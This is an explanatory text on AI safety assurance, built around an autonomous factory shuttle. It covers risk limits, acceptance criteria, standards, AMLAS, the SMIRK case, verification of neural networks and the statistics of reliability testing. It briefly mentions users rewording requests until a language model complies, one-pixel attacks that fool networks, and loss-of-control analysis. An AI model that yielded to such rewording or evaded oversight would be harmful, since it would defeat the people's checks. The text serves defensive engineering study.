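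The handbook calls its four types "provably complete", but analysts still have to think of the circumstances themselves. STPA also doesn't supply the numbers. In the handbook, the aircraft must brake within "TBD seconds" of landing, where TBD means "to be determined". Engineers can often calculate a braking time from physics, but not how often the shuttle may fail to brake at all. That number has to come from a decision about risk, because STPA considers only the worst case and gives no probabilities.

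### How much risk is acceptable

British safety law requires employers to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", which engineers express as "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Court of Appeal explained the phrase in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed by a collapse underground. An employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of reducing it, and may stop only when these are grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If an extra sensor would halve the shuttle's missed stops, the company would have to fit it even if it cost somewhat more than the value of avoiding the injuries.

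ALARP usually applies between two limits. In its 2001 guidance, Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested that a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is intolerable when imposed on members of the public, whatever it would cost to reduce. It regards a yearly risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, whether a risk is low enough depends on what precautions are available and what they cost, so the answer can change as sensors get cheaper.

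The other common rule is that a machine should be no worse than a competent human doing the same job. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to frame its safety principles so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", or so that they improve road safety overall. The first standard is stricter than matching the average driver's safety, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

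The human standard is easy to explain to the public but harder to measure. Police and insurers record collisions, but hardly anyone records near misses. The shuttle and human drivers also have to be compared under the same operating conditions, since drivers on a slow factory route will have fewer serious accidents per hour than drivers in a city. A shuttle may also make different mistakes from a person. It could be safer overall but fail to notice people in wheelchairs more often than a human driver would, and an average would not show this.

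Neither rule is enough alone. A shuttle could match a careful driver even though its maker left out a cheap sensor that would have made it ten times safer, an omission ALARP would not permit. But ALARP could allow a shuttle somewhat worse than a human driver if improving it were expensive. It seems sensible to treat human performance as the minimum and then ask what more is reasonably practicable. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other AI systems that act physically, assumes no common level of acceptable risk across applications, so somebody has to decide what is acceptable for each one.

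Suppose the shuttle company and its regulator agree on a limit of one dangerous missed stop per million operating hours. A missed stop is dangerous if the shuttle would hit the person unless someone else intervened or the person got out of the way. At that rate, a single shuttle running 12 hours a day would have one dangerous missed stop about every 228 years, but a fleet of a hundred would have one about every two years and three months, so the regulator should know the size of the fleet before agreeing to the limit. Since 2015, European railway rules have used a design target of one failure per ten million operating hours for technical functions whose failure could directly cause an accident with at least one death. The shuttle's limit is ten times looser, though some of the missed stops it counts would end without a collision.

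### Dividing the risk among the parts

The limit is per hour, but the shuttle can miss a pedestrian only when there is one to miss. With 20 pedestrians crossing each hour, the allowed probability of a dangerous miss per encounter is

10⁻⁶ ÷ 20 = 5 × 10⁻⁸,

or one in 20 million. Demonstrating this for the perception component alone, at 95% confidence, would take about 60 million encounters without a miss. The engineers therefore add a separate emergency brake with its own sensor, which misses one case in 1,000. If the two fail independently, the probability that both miss the same person is the product of their miss rates. Calling the perception component's rate p, the requirement becomes

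p × 10⁻³ ≤ 5 × 10⁻⁸, so p ≤ 5 × 10⁻⁵.

The perception component is now allowed to miss one pedestrian in 20,000, a thousand times the previous limit. This looser limit depends on the two sensors failing independently, which they would not do in heavy rain that affects both.

The calculation also uses the whole allowance for missed detections and leaves nothing for other causes, such as worn brake pads or a software crash. If the engineers kept half of it for those causes, the perception component could miss only one pedestrian in 40,000. The rate of dangerous missed stops also depends on how many people cross the route. If the factory changed its shifts and 200 people an hour crossed, the same shuttle would have ten dangerous missed stops per million hours, even if it detected people as well as before. The operating conditions should therefore include the crossing rate, and someone has to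 keep measuring it.

The limit of 5 × 10⁻⁵ applies to a whole encounter, during which the camera may take dozens of images. Because misses cluster, the error rate per image is not enough to determine whether the network meets the limit.

### Acceptance criteria

The last step is to write the results as acceptance criteria, which are thresholds that the system must meet before anyone may use it. The Australian Government asks its agencies for criteria that are "specific, objective and verifiable" and describe when a potential harm is adequately controlled. This is far more useful than Australia's one-line principle on reliability and safety, although the same guidance then recommends "a very high level of accuracy" for high-stakes decisions, which is neither specific nor verifiable. For the shuttle, the criteria could include:

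- The perception component misses no more than one pedestrian in 20,000 encounters, at 95% confidence, across the stated light and weather.
- The emergency brake misses no more than one case in 1,000, counted among the people whom the perception component has missed.
- From 20 kilometres an hour, on a wet or dry surface, the shuttle stops within eight metres of the point where a person becomes visible.
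- The shuttle makes no more than one unnecessary hard stop in 100 hours.

The final criterion protects passengers and keeps the shuttle useful. Without it, the company could meet the other criteria with a vehicle that hardly moves. MOSTI did not specify how to balance failing safe against staying reliable. Limiting both misses and needless stops requires the engineers to find that balance.

The company has to set the criteria before testing. Otherwise it can make a disappointing result, such as one miss in 12,000, the new threshold. The Australian guidance also recommends a test plan with methods and metrics for the criteria, and a report that analyses the root causes of any failures. It recommends that agencies keep monitoring the criteria once the system is in use. For the shuttle, this would include monitoring the number of people crossing its route.

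### What the international standards add

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have published several documents that help with these steps. ISO/IEC 22989, from 2022, provides a shared vocabulary, but its users still have to add the measurements. It defines reliability as consistent intended behaviour and results, without the probability or stated conditions that an engineer needs. It defines robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which is so broad that no system could pass a test of it.

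ISO/IEC 25059 adapts an older model of software quality to AI, dividing quality into characteristics that a developer can measure separately. According to arc42's *ISO 25059*, a guide for software architects, the characteristics added for AI include robustness, and safety means avoiding harm "in a specified context of use". The guide lists "intervenability", which concerns whether an operator can step in, under security. Governments also disagree about where control belongs. The 2023 edition of the standard is in force. Members voted on a draft second edition, ISO/IEC's *Software engineering — Systems and software Quality Requirements and Evaluation (SQuaRE)* (2026), between December 2025 and March 2026, and arc42 already refers to a final draft. A separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 8200, covers human control in more detail.

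The general standard IEC 61508 defines functional safety as the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly (quoted in Egawa and Mariani, *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, 2022). The shuttle's emergency brake is such a system. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers three ways of combining AI with functional safety. AI can be part of the protective function, as in an emergency brake that uses a neural network. A conventional protective function can guard equipment that AI controls, as when a simple radar brake protects a shuttle with learned perception. Engineers can also use AI to design the protective function. The second arrangement is usually the easiest to justify, because the older methods still apply to the brake.

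TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives engineers information but no requirements to comply with. Its planned successor, the TS 22440 series, will have requirements in Part 1, guidance in Part 2 and examples in Part 3. According to the proposal on the site of BSI, the British standards body, the series is needed because existing functional safety standards do not comprehensively cover AI, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. The series is unfinished. DIN, the German standards body, lists Part 1 as a project on its *Artificial intelligence* page, and the comment period for the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

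Carmakers have a more specific document, ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024 as a "publicly available specification" (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains how it fits with two older standards. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken circuit or a programming error. ISO 21448 covers "functional insufficiencies", where nothing is broken but the function isn't good enough, as when a working camera and network fail to detect a pedestrian in low sun. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts the ISO 26262 process so that engineers also allocate safety requirements to the AI system, and revise the vehicle's overall safety concept if the AI system can't meet them. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* lists what those requirements should draw on, including the definition of the possible inputs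 and any insufficiencies found during operation.

These documents would give the shuttle company shared terms and a list of work to do, but not its figure of one missed stop per million hours. IEC 61508 grades continuously operating protective functions by failure rate, in bands from 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour at the lenient end to 10⁻⁹ at the strict end. But the engineers have to work out from the risk which band they need.

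### When nobody can list the uses

Nearly every step is hard to apply to a general-purpose language model. Its developer cannot state one intended purpose, because the same model may draft a letter, check a drug dose and write software. Its operating conditions are roughly anything that someone might type. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* finds a similar difficulty with general-purpose robots. It treats self-driving cars as a useful comparison but not a template, partly because robots have to interpret open-ended instructions.

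The risk budget is even harder to apply to a model. The shuttle's engineers could divide by 20 because they knew how many people crossed the route. A model's developer may know how often it gives a harmful answer to a fixed set of test questions, but that rate holds only for that mix of questions, and users may later ask different ones. Pedestrians do not normally try to evade the shuttle's detector, but some users look for failures on purpose, rewording a request until the model complies and then sharing the wording. An average failure rate of one in 20,000 offers little protection against them.

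The hazard analysis method STPA works better because it starts from losses rather than a list of uses. Researchers have begun to apply it to the most capable models. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives the constraint that safeguards and oversight must "match or exceed the actual capabilities and autonomy level" of a deployed model at all times. That aim is reasonable, but oversight protocols and capabilities have no common unit of comparison, so as it stands the constraint is no easier to test than MOSTI's "ultimate controllability". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* predicts particular difficulty with commands that come at the wrong time or last too long, because AI can act much faster than the people controlling it.

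The usual solution is to assess a particular use of the model instead of the model itself. Suppose a hospital uses a language model only to book appointments. The hospital can state the purpose, limit the model to the booking system and identify unsafe control actions, such as cancelling a scan without the patient's confirmation. It can also count bookings, which lets it calculate the rate of errors per booking. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026) proposes suitable measures for agents, including the rate of unsafe actions, whether the agent waits for confirmation, and whether someone can interrupt it. The results can be used in a functional safety analysis, although the framework is not itself a safety standard.

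This works for the hospital but is harder for the model's developer. Malaysia's proposed Bill would place duties on developers as well as deployers, but a developer can write criteria only for harms that would be unacceptable in any use, or for uses it has anticipated. If the hospital later lets the same model answer patients' medical questions, the old criteria no longer cover the model's use, and the analysis has to start again from the purpose.

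### Are the principles too vague to bind anyone?

Critics of AI principles can object that sentences like MOSTI's don't bind anyone. A company that ran ten trials and one that ran ten million could both truthfully say they had "robustly tested" their shuttles. If no conduct clearly breaches a principle, the principle cannot change what a company does, and may even help the company by giving it official language to describe what it was going to do anyway.

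Defenders can reply that a general principle has to be vague, and that engineers make it specific case by case. "Fail-safe" means little until somebody specifies a shuttle, a route and a stopping distance, such as eight metres. The handbook's ban on the word "unsafe" forces engineers to be this specific. *E-LENS* (2025) extends the approach to ethical aims, treating a loss of fairness as one of the losses that STPA should prevent, so that each control can be traced back to it. Similarly, the legal term "reasonably practicable" is as vague as anything in MOSTI's guidelines, yet British employers have faced prosecution under it for decades.

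The reply is right that a vague principle can produce precise requirements, but the principle doesn't determine which ones, so this doesn't show that it binds anyone. A company that allowed one dangerous missed stop per 10,000 hours would have a criterion just as testable as one per million, but its shuttle would be a hundred times more dangerous. British employers are bound because an inspector or a court can reject their view of what was reasonable. Under Malaysia's voluntary guidelines, the company that chooses the number also decides whether it is good enough.

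## Assuring the data and the trained model

The shuttle company allows its perception component to miss one pedestrian in 20,000. The component is a network trained on example images, so evidence that it meets this limit has to cover both the images and the network. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method for producing such evidence and building a safety argument from it. The method, developed at the University of York, is mainly for models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before anyone uses them.

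### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS has six stages, which run alongside the development of the component. If one stage gives a bad result, the team may have to return to an earlier one.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The system's safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the AI component | Safety requirements for the component |
| Requirements | The component's safety requirements | Measurable requirements for the model's performance and robustness, with the results of expert review or simulation |
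| Data | The model's requirements | Data requirements, three separate data sets, a log of how the team made them, and the results of checks |
| Training | Development data and internal test data | A model, a log of design decisions and internal test results |
| Verification | The model, its requirements and data its developers have not seen | A result for each requirement and a log of the methods |
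| Deployment | The model, the system's safety requirements and realistic scenarios | Test results for the whole system and a log of errors to expect |

When engineers set the scope, they decide how much the system's safety depends on the component. A second sensor or an attentive operator reduces that dependence. Engineers can get the scope wrong by overlooking the conditions where the component will be used. For example, models that predict which COVID-19 patients will die in intensive care are very sensitive to each hospital's admission criteria, which vary with the number of free beds. AMLAS also takes the system's safety requirements as given. A shuttle company using it would accept a limit of one dangerous missed stop per million hours without checking whether that limit is right.

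The requirements stage turns "identify pedestrians near the crossing" into a statement about the network's output. In one of the guidance's examples, the box the network draws around a person must be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains them. This translation can lose some of the original meaning. A simple count of correct answers, for instance, treats all errors alike, although misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 is more dangerous than misreading it as 30.

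Hawkins and colleagues ask for data that are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. Images are relevant if the camera and setting resemble those the system will have in use. Completeness is the hardest to achieve. For a network that recognises 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction, there are 16,856 combinations (43 × 7 × 7 × 8). A team will rarely have data for all of them, so it has to identify the gaps and explain why they are tolerable. As an example of poor balance, the guidance cites a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, because 93.6% of its training data came from men. Labels can also be inaccurate. In a study of retinal scans, a model made 30% fewer errors after three specialists settled their disagreements about the labels instead of taking a majority vote.

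The developers train candidate models on the development data and compare them on the internal test data. The usual danger is overfitting, where a model learns accidental details of its training examples and does worse on new ones. For verification, other people collect a third data set designed to make the model fail. They hide it from the developers, because a developer who saw an image the model got wrong could add it to the training data, which might fix that failure but leave the underlying weakness.

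The assumptions behind the earlier stages may stop holding in deployment, for example when someone drives at night with a detector that its developers verified in daylight. The system must also cope with errors that the developers already expect. Hawkins and colleagues suggest using the majority result from several consecutive camera images, though this helps less than one might expect because the detector often misses an object in several images in a row.

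### SMIRK, a complete application from 2022

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published what they believed was the first complete application of AMLAS by people other than its inventors. SMIRK is an emergency brake for pedestrians that exists only in a driving simulator. When its radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a network checks the camera image to see whether the object is a pedestrian. This network has about 7.5 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A second network then checks whether the image resembles the training data, and SMIRK brakes only if it does. SMIRK is designed for easy conditions, on a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, with no other traffic, at most one pedestrian and a top speed of 70 kilometres an hour.

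Borg and colleagues found two hazards. SMIRK could miss a pedestrian, though the driver might still brake. It could also brake hard for something harmless, which the driver could not counteract. The requirements therefore limit both misses and false alarms. The team took the main requirement, 93% accuracy within 80 metres, from an example in the AMLAS guidance and then confirmed by experiment that it suited SMIRK. The shuttle's limit, by contrast, came from a decision about acceptable risk.

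There were 20 data requirements. The images had to cover distances from 10 to 100 metres, people standing still or moving at up to 15 kilometres an hour, and every angle from which the camera could see someone upright. To meet the requirements, the team simulated eight human figures in 616 scenarios each, along with five shapes, such as cones and cubes, that SMIRK should ignore. They used different figures for training, internal testing and verification. The simulator limited how balanced the data could be, because its child figures were all boys and its road workers were all men.

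Separate engineers then ran the verification tests on 208,884 images. The table shows their main results.

| Measure | Limit | Camera network alone | With the detector for unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a correct detection, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Images with a missed pedestrian, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False alarms per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
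| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The first row understates the network's performance because the team divided by all images, including those without a pedestrian. On its own, the network found the pedestrian in 99.9% of the images that contained one. However, it raised too many false alarms, so SMIRK needs the second network, an autoencoder. This compresses the part of the image around the detected object into 1,024 numbers and tries to rebuild it from them. It learned from the training images alone, so it rebuilds objects well only when they resemble the ones in those images. SMIRK rejects an object if the rebuilt picture differs too much from the original.

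The autoencoder rejected every cube and pyramid in the verification images, but it also rejected people. Misses within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927. Men accounted for 92% of the extra misses, and the only adult man in the verification data was a construction worker. A businesswoman, who like him was absent from the training data, accounted for only 13. Presumably the worker's clothes looked less like those of the three figures used in training. Such misses would matter a great deal on a factory site, especially because SMIRK keeps ignoring any object it has rejected once.

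For the last row of the table, the written requirement allows two or more misses in only 1% of runs of five images, but Borg and colleagues checked the results against 3%. Under the requirements as written, the camera network alone exceeds the limit on false alarms, and the two networks together exceed the limit on repeated misses. Neither version therefore meets every requirement, although the team concluded that the complete system did.

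In tests of the whole system, SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards the car, which hit them at almost full speed. SMIRK never braked for a shape. The scenarios with a pedestrian covered every pair of settings, such as a child with a fast car, but they were a small sample of the 2,430 possible combinations and too few to estimate a failure rate.

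Borg and colleagues did not determine how much of the safety case would hold in a real vehicle. Simulated scenes contain only what somebody puts in them, so SMIRK was tested with hardly any of the harmless objects that line a real road. They also excluded deliberate attacks and did not examine how SMIRK would work alongside a car's other driver aids. The camera network still found only 84% of pedestrians at the edge of the picture.

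Engineers have since moved on to more complicated components. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) lists similar assurance work on the component of Baidu's Apollo driving software that predicts the paths of other road users, and on vehicles that learn by trial and error.

### Testing with disturbances

Robustness testing shows how performance changes as testers degrade the input in a controlled way. Let A(0) be the share of pedestrians that a network finds in clean images and A(s) the share it finds when the tester adds a disturbance of strength s. For the shuttle, s could be the amount of blur from dirt on the lens. The loss of performance is A(0) − A(s). The tester can increase s until A(s) falls below the acceptance criterion, and the engineers can exclude anything stronger from the operating conditions.

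Blurring a photograph doesn't move the pedestrian in it, so the original label still applies, and one labelled photograph can provide hundreds of tests. Testers can also work without labels. Borg and colleagues describe DeepTest, a tool that alters road images in ways that should have a predictable effect on a self-driving network's behaviour and reports when the effect differs. Another tool, DeepXplore, searches for images on which several similar networks give different outputs, since at least one must be wrong.

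Such tests cover only the disturbances and strengths that the testers tried. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a network that predicts a car's stopping distance is safe at every tested combination of temperature, humidity and rain except three. The testers can't tell from these results how far the unsafe region around each point extends, so they have to gather more data there. Random disturbances can also miss the worst case. Rueß and Burton mention "one pixel attacks", in which an attacker fools a network by changing a single well-chosen pixel.

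### Proving that the answer stays the same

Formal verification replaces the sample of disturbed images with a mathematical proof about all of them. Let x be an image and ε the largest disturbance under consideration. The network is robust at x if

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, the output class for x′ is the same as for x.

The expression ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two images, which verifiers often measure as the largest change in any single pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and ε is one step on that scale, each value can fall by one, stay the same or rise by one. An image with only 1,000 values then has about 3¹⁰⁰⁰ disturbed versions, far too many to test one by one.

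A verification tool avoids this by calculating with ranges. It gives each pixel a lowest and highest value, then works out layer by layer the range of each number in the network. If the score for "pedestrian" is always at least 4.1 and the score for "empty road" is never more than 3.7, this proves that the network won't mistake the pedestrian for an empty road in any disturbed version of the image. However, the calculated ranges are usually wider than the true ones, so they may overlap even if the network is robust. The tool then divides the problem into cases, such as one where a particular neuron is active and one where it is not. With k undecided neurons there can be 2ᵏ cases, so large networks are very difficult to verify. The search ends with a proof, a counterexample or no answer in the time allowed.

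*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest comparison of such tools. Eleven teams took part, up from eight the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The largest network in the 2026 problems was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 18 times as many as SMIRK's camera network. Most of the other photograph classifiers had a few million parameters or fewer. The 18 problems for the largest network ranged from changing one pixel to changing all 150,528 pixel values, with an average of 20 minutes for each. Researchers therefore attempt to verify networks of this size, though including a problem in the competition does not mean that any tool solved it.

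How hard a network is to verify depends only partly on its number of parameters. Some networks with more than 60 million parameters had only two or five inputs that could vary, while two image classifiers built as transformers, the design behind language models, had fewer than 80,000 parameters. Their creators kept them small because transformers are hard to verify. These two classified only about 60% of undisturbed images correctly, which illustrates a limit of the definition, since it requires the answer to stay the same but not to be correct.

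The tools can also be wrong. The organisers deducted 150 points for an incorrect result and gave only 10 for a correct one. Even a correct proof may assume exact arithmetic, but the computer running the network rounds its numbers, which can change the answer in borderline cases.

A proof for small changes in pixels gives little assurance about fog. Fog might raise the brightness of a dark coat from 40 to 120, which is 80 times the one-step limit. Increasing ε to 80 would not help, because the permitted images would then include many in which the coat blends into the road behind it. No network could find the pedestrian in those images, so the property would be false even for a good detector. The proofs also give little assurance about new kinds of vehicle, because each one covers only images close to one the engineers already have, and a photograph of an unfamiliar vehicle is not close to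 any of those. Hawkins and colleagues therefore accept such a proof as useful evidence only if somebody can translate ε into something meaningful in the system's environment.

Engineers can verify a network over physical quantities instead of pixels. In one set of competition problems, a generator network draws a road scene from five numbers, one of which is the distance to the vehicle ahead, and a second network estimates that distance from the picture. A verification tool then tries to prove that the estimate stays close to the true distance for every scene in a given range. Engineers could in principle add fog density as another number. The proof would then cover all the fog that the generator can draw, but they would still need tests to show that real fog looks like the generated fog.

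### What carries over to language models

Much of AMLAS does not depend on the type of model. The hospital that uses a language model to book appointments can still set the scope, write requirements, collect test requests and try out the whole booking system. But it cannot inspect the training data, so it cannot check whether they were relevant, complete, balanced or accurate.

*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of how organisations apply responsible AI principles in working systems. The methods include provenance records, which trace where a model's data came from, and automatic checks that block any model without them. These would help the hospital only if the model's developer supplied the records. The evidence for these methods is also thin, because many of the studies propose designs or prototypes and fewer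 evaluate them in realistic use. The hospital can do more at the verification stage, which requires access to the model but not to its training data. It should write its own test requests, because it cannot rule out that a published test was in the training data.

The definition of robustness applies poorly to language models because it depends on a fixed set of output classes. A language model can confirm the same appointment in many ways, and each wording is a different output. Distance between inputs is also hard to define, since "Cancel my scan" and "Don't cancel my scan" differ by one word but require opposite actions. The verification competition included a language task, but its network had only about 4,000 parameters and sorted sentences into classes, with each sentence represented by 30 numbers.

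The hospital can restore a fixed set of outputs by limiting the model to a list of actions, such as booking, moving or cancelling an appointment. Its testers can then reword each request in many ways, add spelling mistakes and count how often the chosen action changes. This is the ordinary robustness testing used on image models, applied to text. It measures how much performance drops but does not prove that no wording would cause an error.

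Yu and colleagues take a similar approach to cars that accept spoken or written instructions. These cars use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and text into driving commands. A passenger might tell such a car to reverse when somebody is standing behind it. Yu and colleagues therefore divide the safety argument into two claims, that the car rejects dangerous instructions and that it carries out safe ones, and examine both in situations such as overtaking, turning round and reversing. They applied the method to the SimLingo system, which, like SMIRK, drives in a simulator. Testers can score whether the car accepts or rejects an instruction, but the range of possible instructions is open-ended, and an instruction that is safe on an empty road can be dangerous a minute later.

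Model updates are a further difficulty. Under AMLAS, a team must repeat the deployment stage whenever it updates the model. But if the hospital uses its model over the internet, the provider can replace it without the hospital doing anything. Nirujan and colleagues point out that a model's performance can decline while the usual technical readings, such as processor and memory use, stay normal. They describe automatic checks that block any update that falls below a safety threshold, but an organisation can use these only if it controls when the update takes effect.

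The hospital should therefore insist on a fixed version in its contract and run its own tests before accepting a new version. Each run sends the test requests to the provider. Unless the provider agrees not to train on them, the hospital has to keep writing new requests so that its verification data doesn't gradually become training data.

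## Estimating reliability from tests and use

Before the shuttle company can use its perception component, it has to show at 95% confidence that the component misses no more than one pedestrian in 20,000. Tests on disturbed images and proofs about small pixel changes cannot establish such a rate, so the company has to run the component around pedestrians, in trials or in service, and count the misses.

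### The arithmetic of a clean record

If the component misses each pedestrian with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of getting through n encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The company needs a trial so long that a component at the limit would rarely get through it by luck. If C is the confidence it wants, such as 0.95, the chance of a lucky pass must be at most 1 − C:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C.

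Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, a claim at 95% confidence takes about 3/p tests without a failure, and a claim at 99% takes about 4.6/p. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, tabulate both figures for the failure limits in the functional safety standard IEC 61508.

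To show that the shuttle meets its limit of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the company needs about 60,000 encounters without a miss. At 20 people an hour, that takes 3,000 hours, or 250 days for one shuttle running 12 hours a day. Without the separate emergency brake, the company would need 60 million encounters, or 3 million hours, which would take the same shuttle about 685 years.

A trial with one miss needs more encounters than a trial with none. The chance of at most one miss in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which falls to 5% when n is about 4.7/p. The same method gives the trial length for two or more misses.

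| Misses in the trial | Encounters needed at 95% confidence | For the shuttle's limit | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/p | 60,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/p | 95,000 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/p | 126,000 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.8/p | 155,000 | 7,800 |

The company should choose a row before testing starts. If it plans for 60,000 encounters but extends the test to 95,000 after one miss, a component exactly at the limit has a 7.6% chance of passing at either point, instead of 5%.

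The trial also often fails components that meet the criterion. A component that misses exactly one person in 20,000 meets it but has only a 5% chance of getting through 60,000 encounters without a miss. A component with half that miss rate passes less than a quarter of the time, and one with a tenth of it passes about 74% of the time. Engineers who want to prove that a component meets the criterion therefore have to build one that is much better than the criterion requires.

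"95% confidence" means that a component worse than the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing the trial. Ladkin and Littlewood make the common mistake of treating it as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software meets its requirement. If a company tested 100 components, of which 99 were slightly worse than the limit and one was perfect, about five of the bad ones would pass along with the perfect one. Most of the components that passed would therefore be bad.

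### What the formula takes for granted

Each kind of encounter must be as likely in the trial as it will be in service, and Ladkin and Littlewood insist that "similar" is not good enough. Their example is software with a hidden maintenance mode, which a particular combination of inputs switches on. Past records don't include that combination because nobody counts maintenance as operation. If a new user's equipment occasionally sends it, the software will fail each time, despite its clean record. In another case, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

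Ladkin and Littlewood go further when they discuss operating systems, and require exactly the same inputs to occur again in future. That seems too strict, because a random sample of encounters can support an estimate of the failure rate without containing every future encounter, just as a pollster need not interview every voter. But a company's records are seldom a random sample. If the shuttle ran its trial in the dry season, even a very large number of encounters would not show how often it fails in the monsoon.

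The encounters must also be independent. The factory may have only 300 people who cross the route, so 60,000 encounters would mean about 200 with each of them. If the detector recognises a person's outline and clothes on Monday, it will probably do so again on Tuesday, so the second encounter adds little evidence. The trial also never tested the detector on someone in a wheelchair, as a new employee might be. For some causes of failure, the number of different people is a better guide to the strength of the evidence than the number of encounters.

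The system must stay the same throughout. When the engineers retrain the network after finding a miss, they have a new component, and strictly speaking their count goes back to zero. The hospital that books appointments through a language model has the same problem whenever the provider replaces the model.

Ladkin and Littlewood add that someone must detect every failure. The shuttle's own log is not enough, because when the network misses a pedestrian who then steps aside, the log records an empty road. The company needs another sensor or people to review the video. If the reviewers catch only half the misses, 60,000 encounters without a recorded miss support a limit of one in 10,000 instead of one in 20,000.

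### Failures too rare to test for

In 1993, two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, applied this kind of reasoning to aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in ten billion hours. Testing a single copy would take 1.14 million years, on average, to produce one failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and a single failure gives only a poor estimate of the rate.

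Butler and Finelli estimated how long it would take to meet the aircraft requirement by repairing each fault found in testing. They used data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% per input after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs. But faults become harder to find as they become rarer, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

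Running tests faster than real time helps when a system receives few inputs. Butler and Finelli calculated that, if each test took a tenth of a second, testers would need 1.3 years to check a system that receives one input a day. They dismissed this approach for flight controls, which handle ten or more inputs a second. The hospital's language model handles perhaps one request a minute, and a tester can send it thousands overnight. The hospital therefore has enough time to test, but it has difficulty writing requests that resemble what patients will ask.

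*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) sets out the same limit for software that must be extremely dependable. The standards have not really resolved it. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, but another part of the standard states that such testing can hardly demonstrate the highest reliability.

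The shuttle company seems to have avoided the problem by adding a separate emergency brake, on the assumption that the brake and the camera network fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue that when several programs back each other up, experiments cannot justify this assumption if the required failure rate is extremely low. For example, to show that the brake misses no more than one in 1,000 of the people the network has missed, the company needs about 3,000 such people. If the network misses one person in 20,000, finding them will take 60 million encounters, as many as the company would have needed without the brake.

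A trial of the brake with ordinary pedestrians would take only 3,000 encounters, or 150 hours, but it would not show how the brake performs when the cameras fail. The engineers have to create those failures, for example with dummies in dark clothing, heavy artificial rain or a covered lens. This makes the number of encounters needed manageable, but they need to argue that the staged failures resemble the ones that will occur in service.

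Some engineers question whether software has to be so reliable. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, accepts that testing cannot establish a low enough failure rate for systems such as aircraft electronics. According to Ladkin and Littlewood, he argues that the expected number of accidents is still limited, because other safeguards may prevent an accident and engineers correct the software once a failure comes to light. If they correct a fault across the whole fleet after its first failure, that fault can cause no more accidents. The argument is strong for conventional programs, where a repair usually removes the fault, but weaker for neural networks, because retraining may not fix the failure and may cause new ones.

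### Driving until the numbers are large enough

Cars need less testing than aircraft, but still a great deal. In the United States, human drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock used the no-failure formula to calculate that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than this. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take the same fleet about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years.

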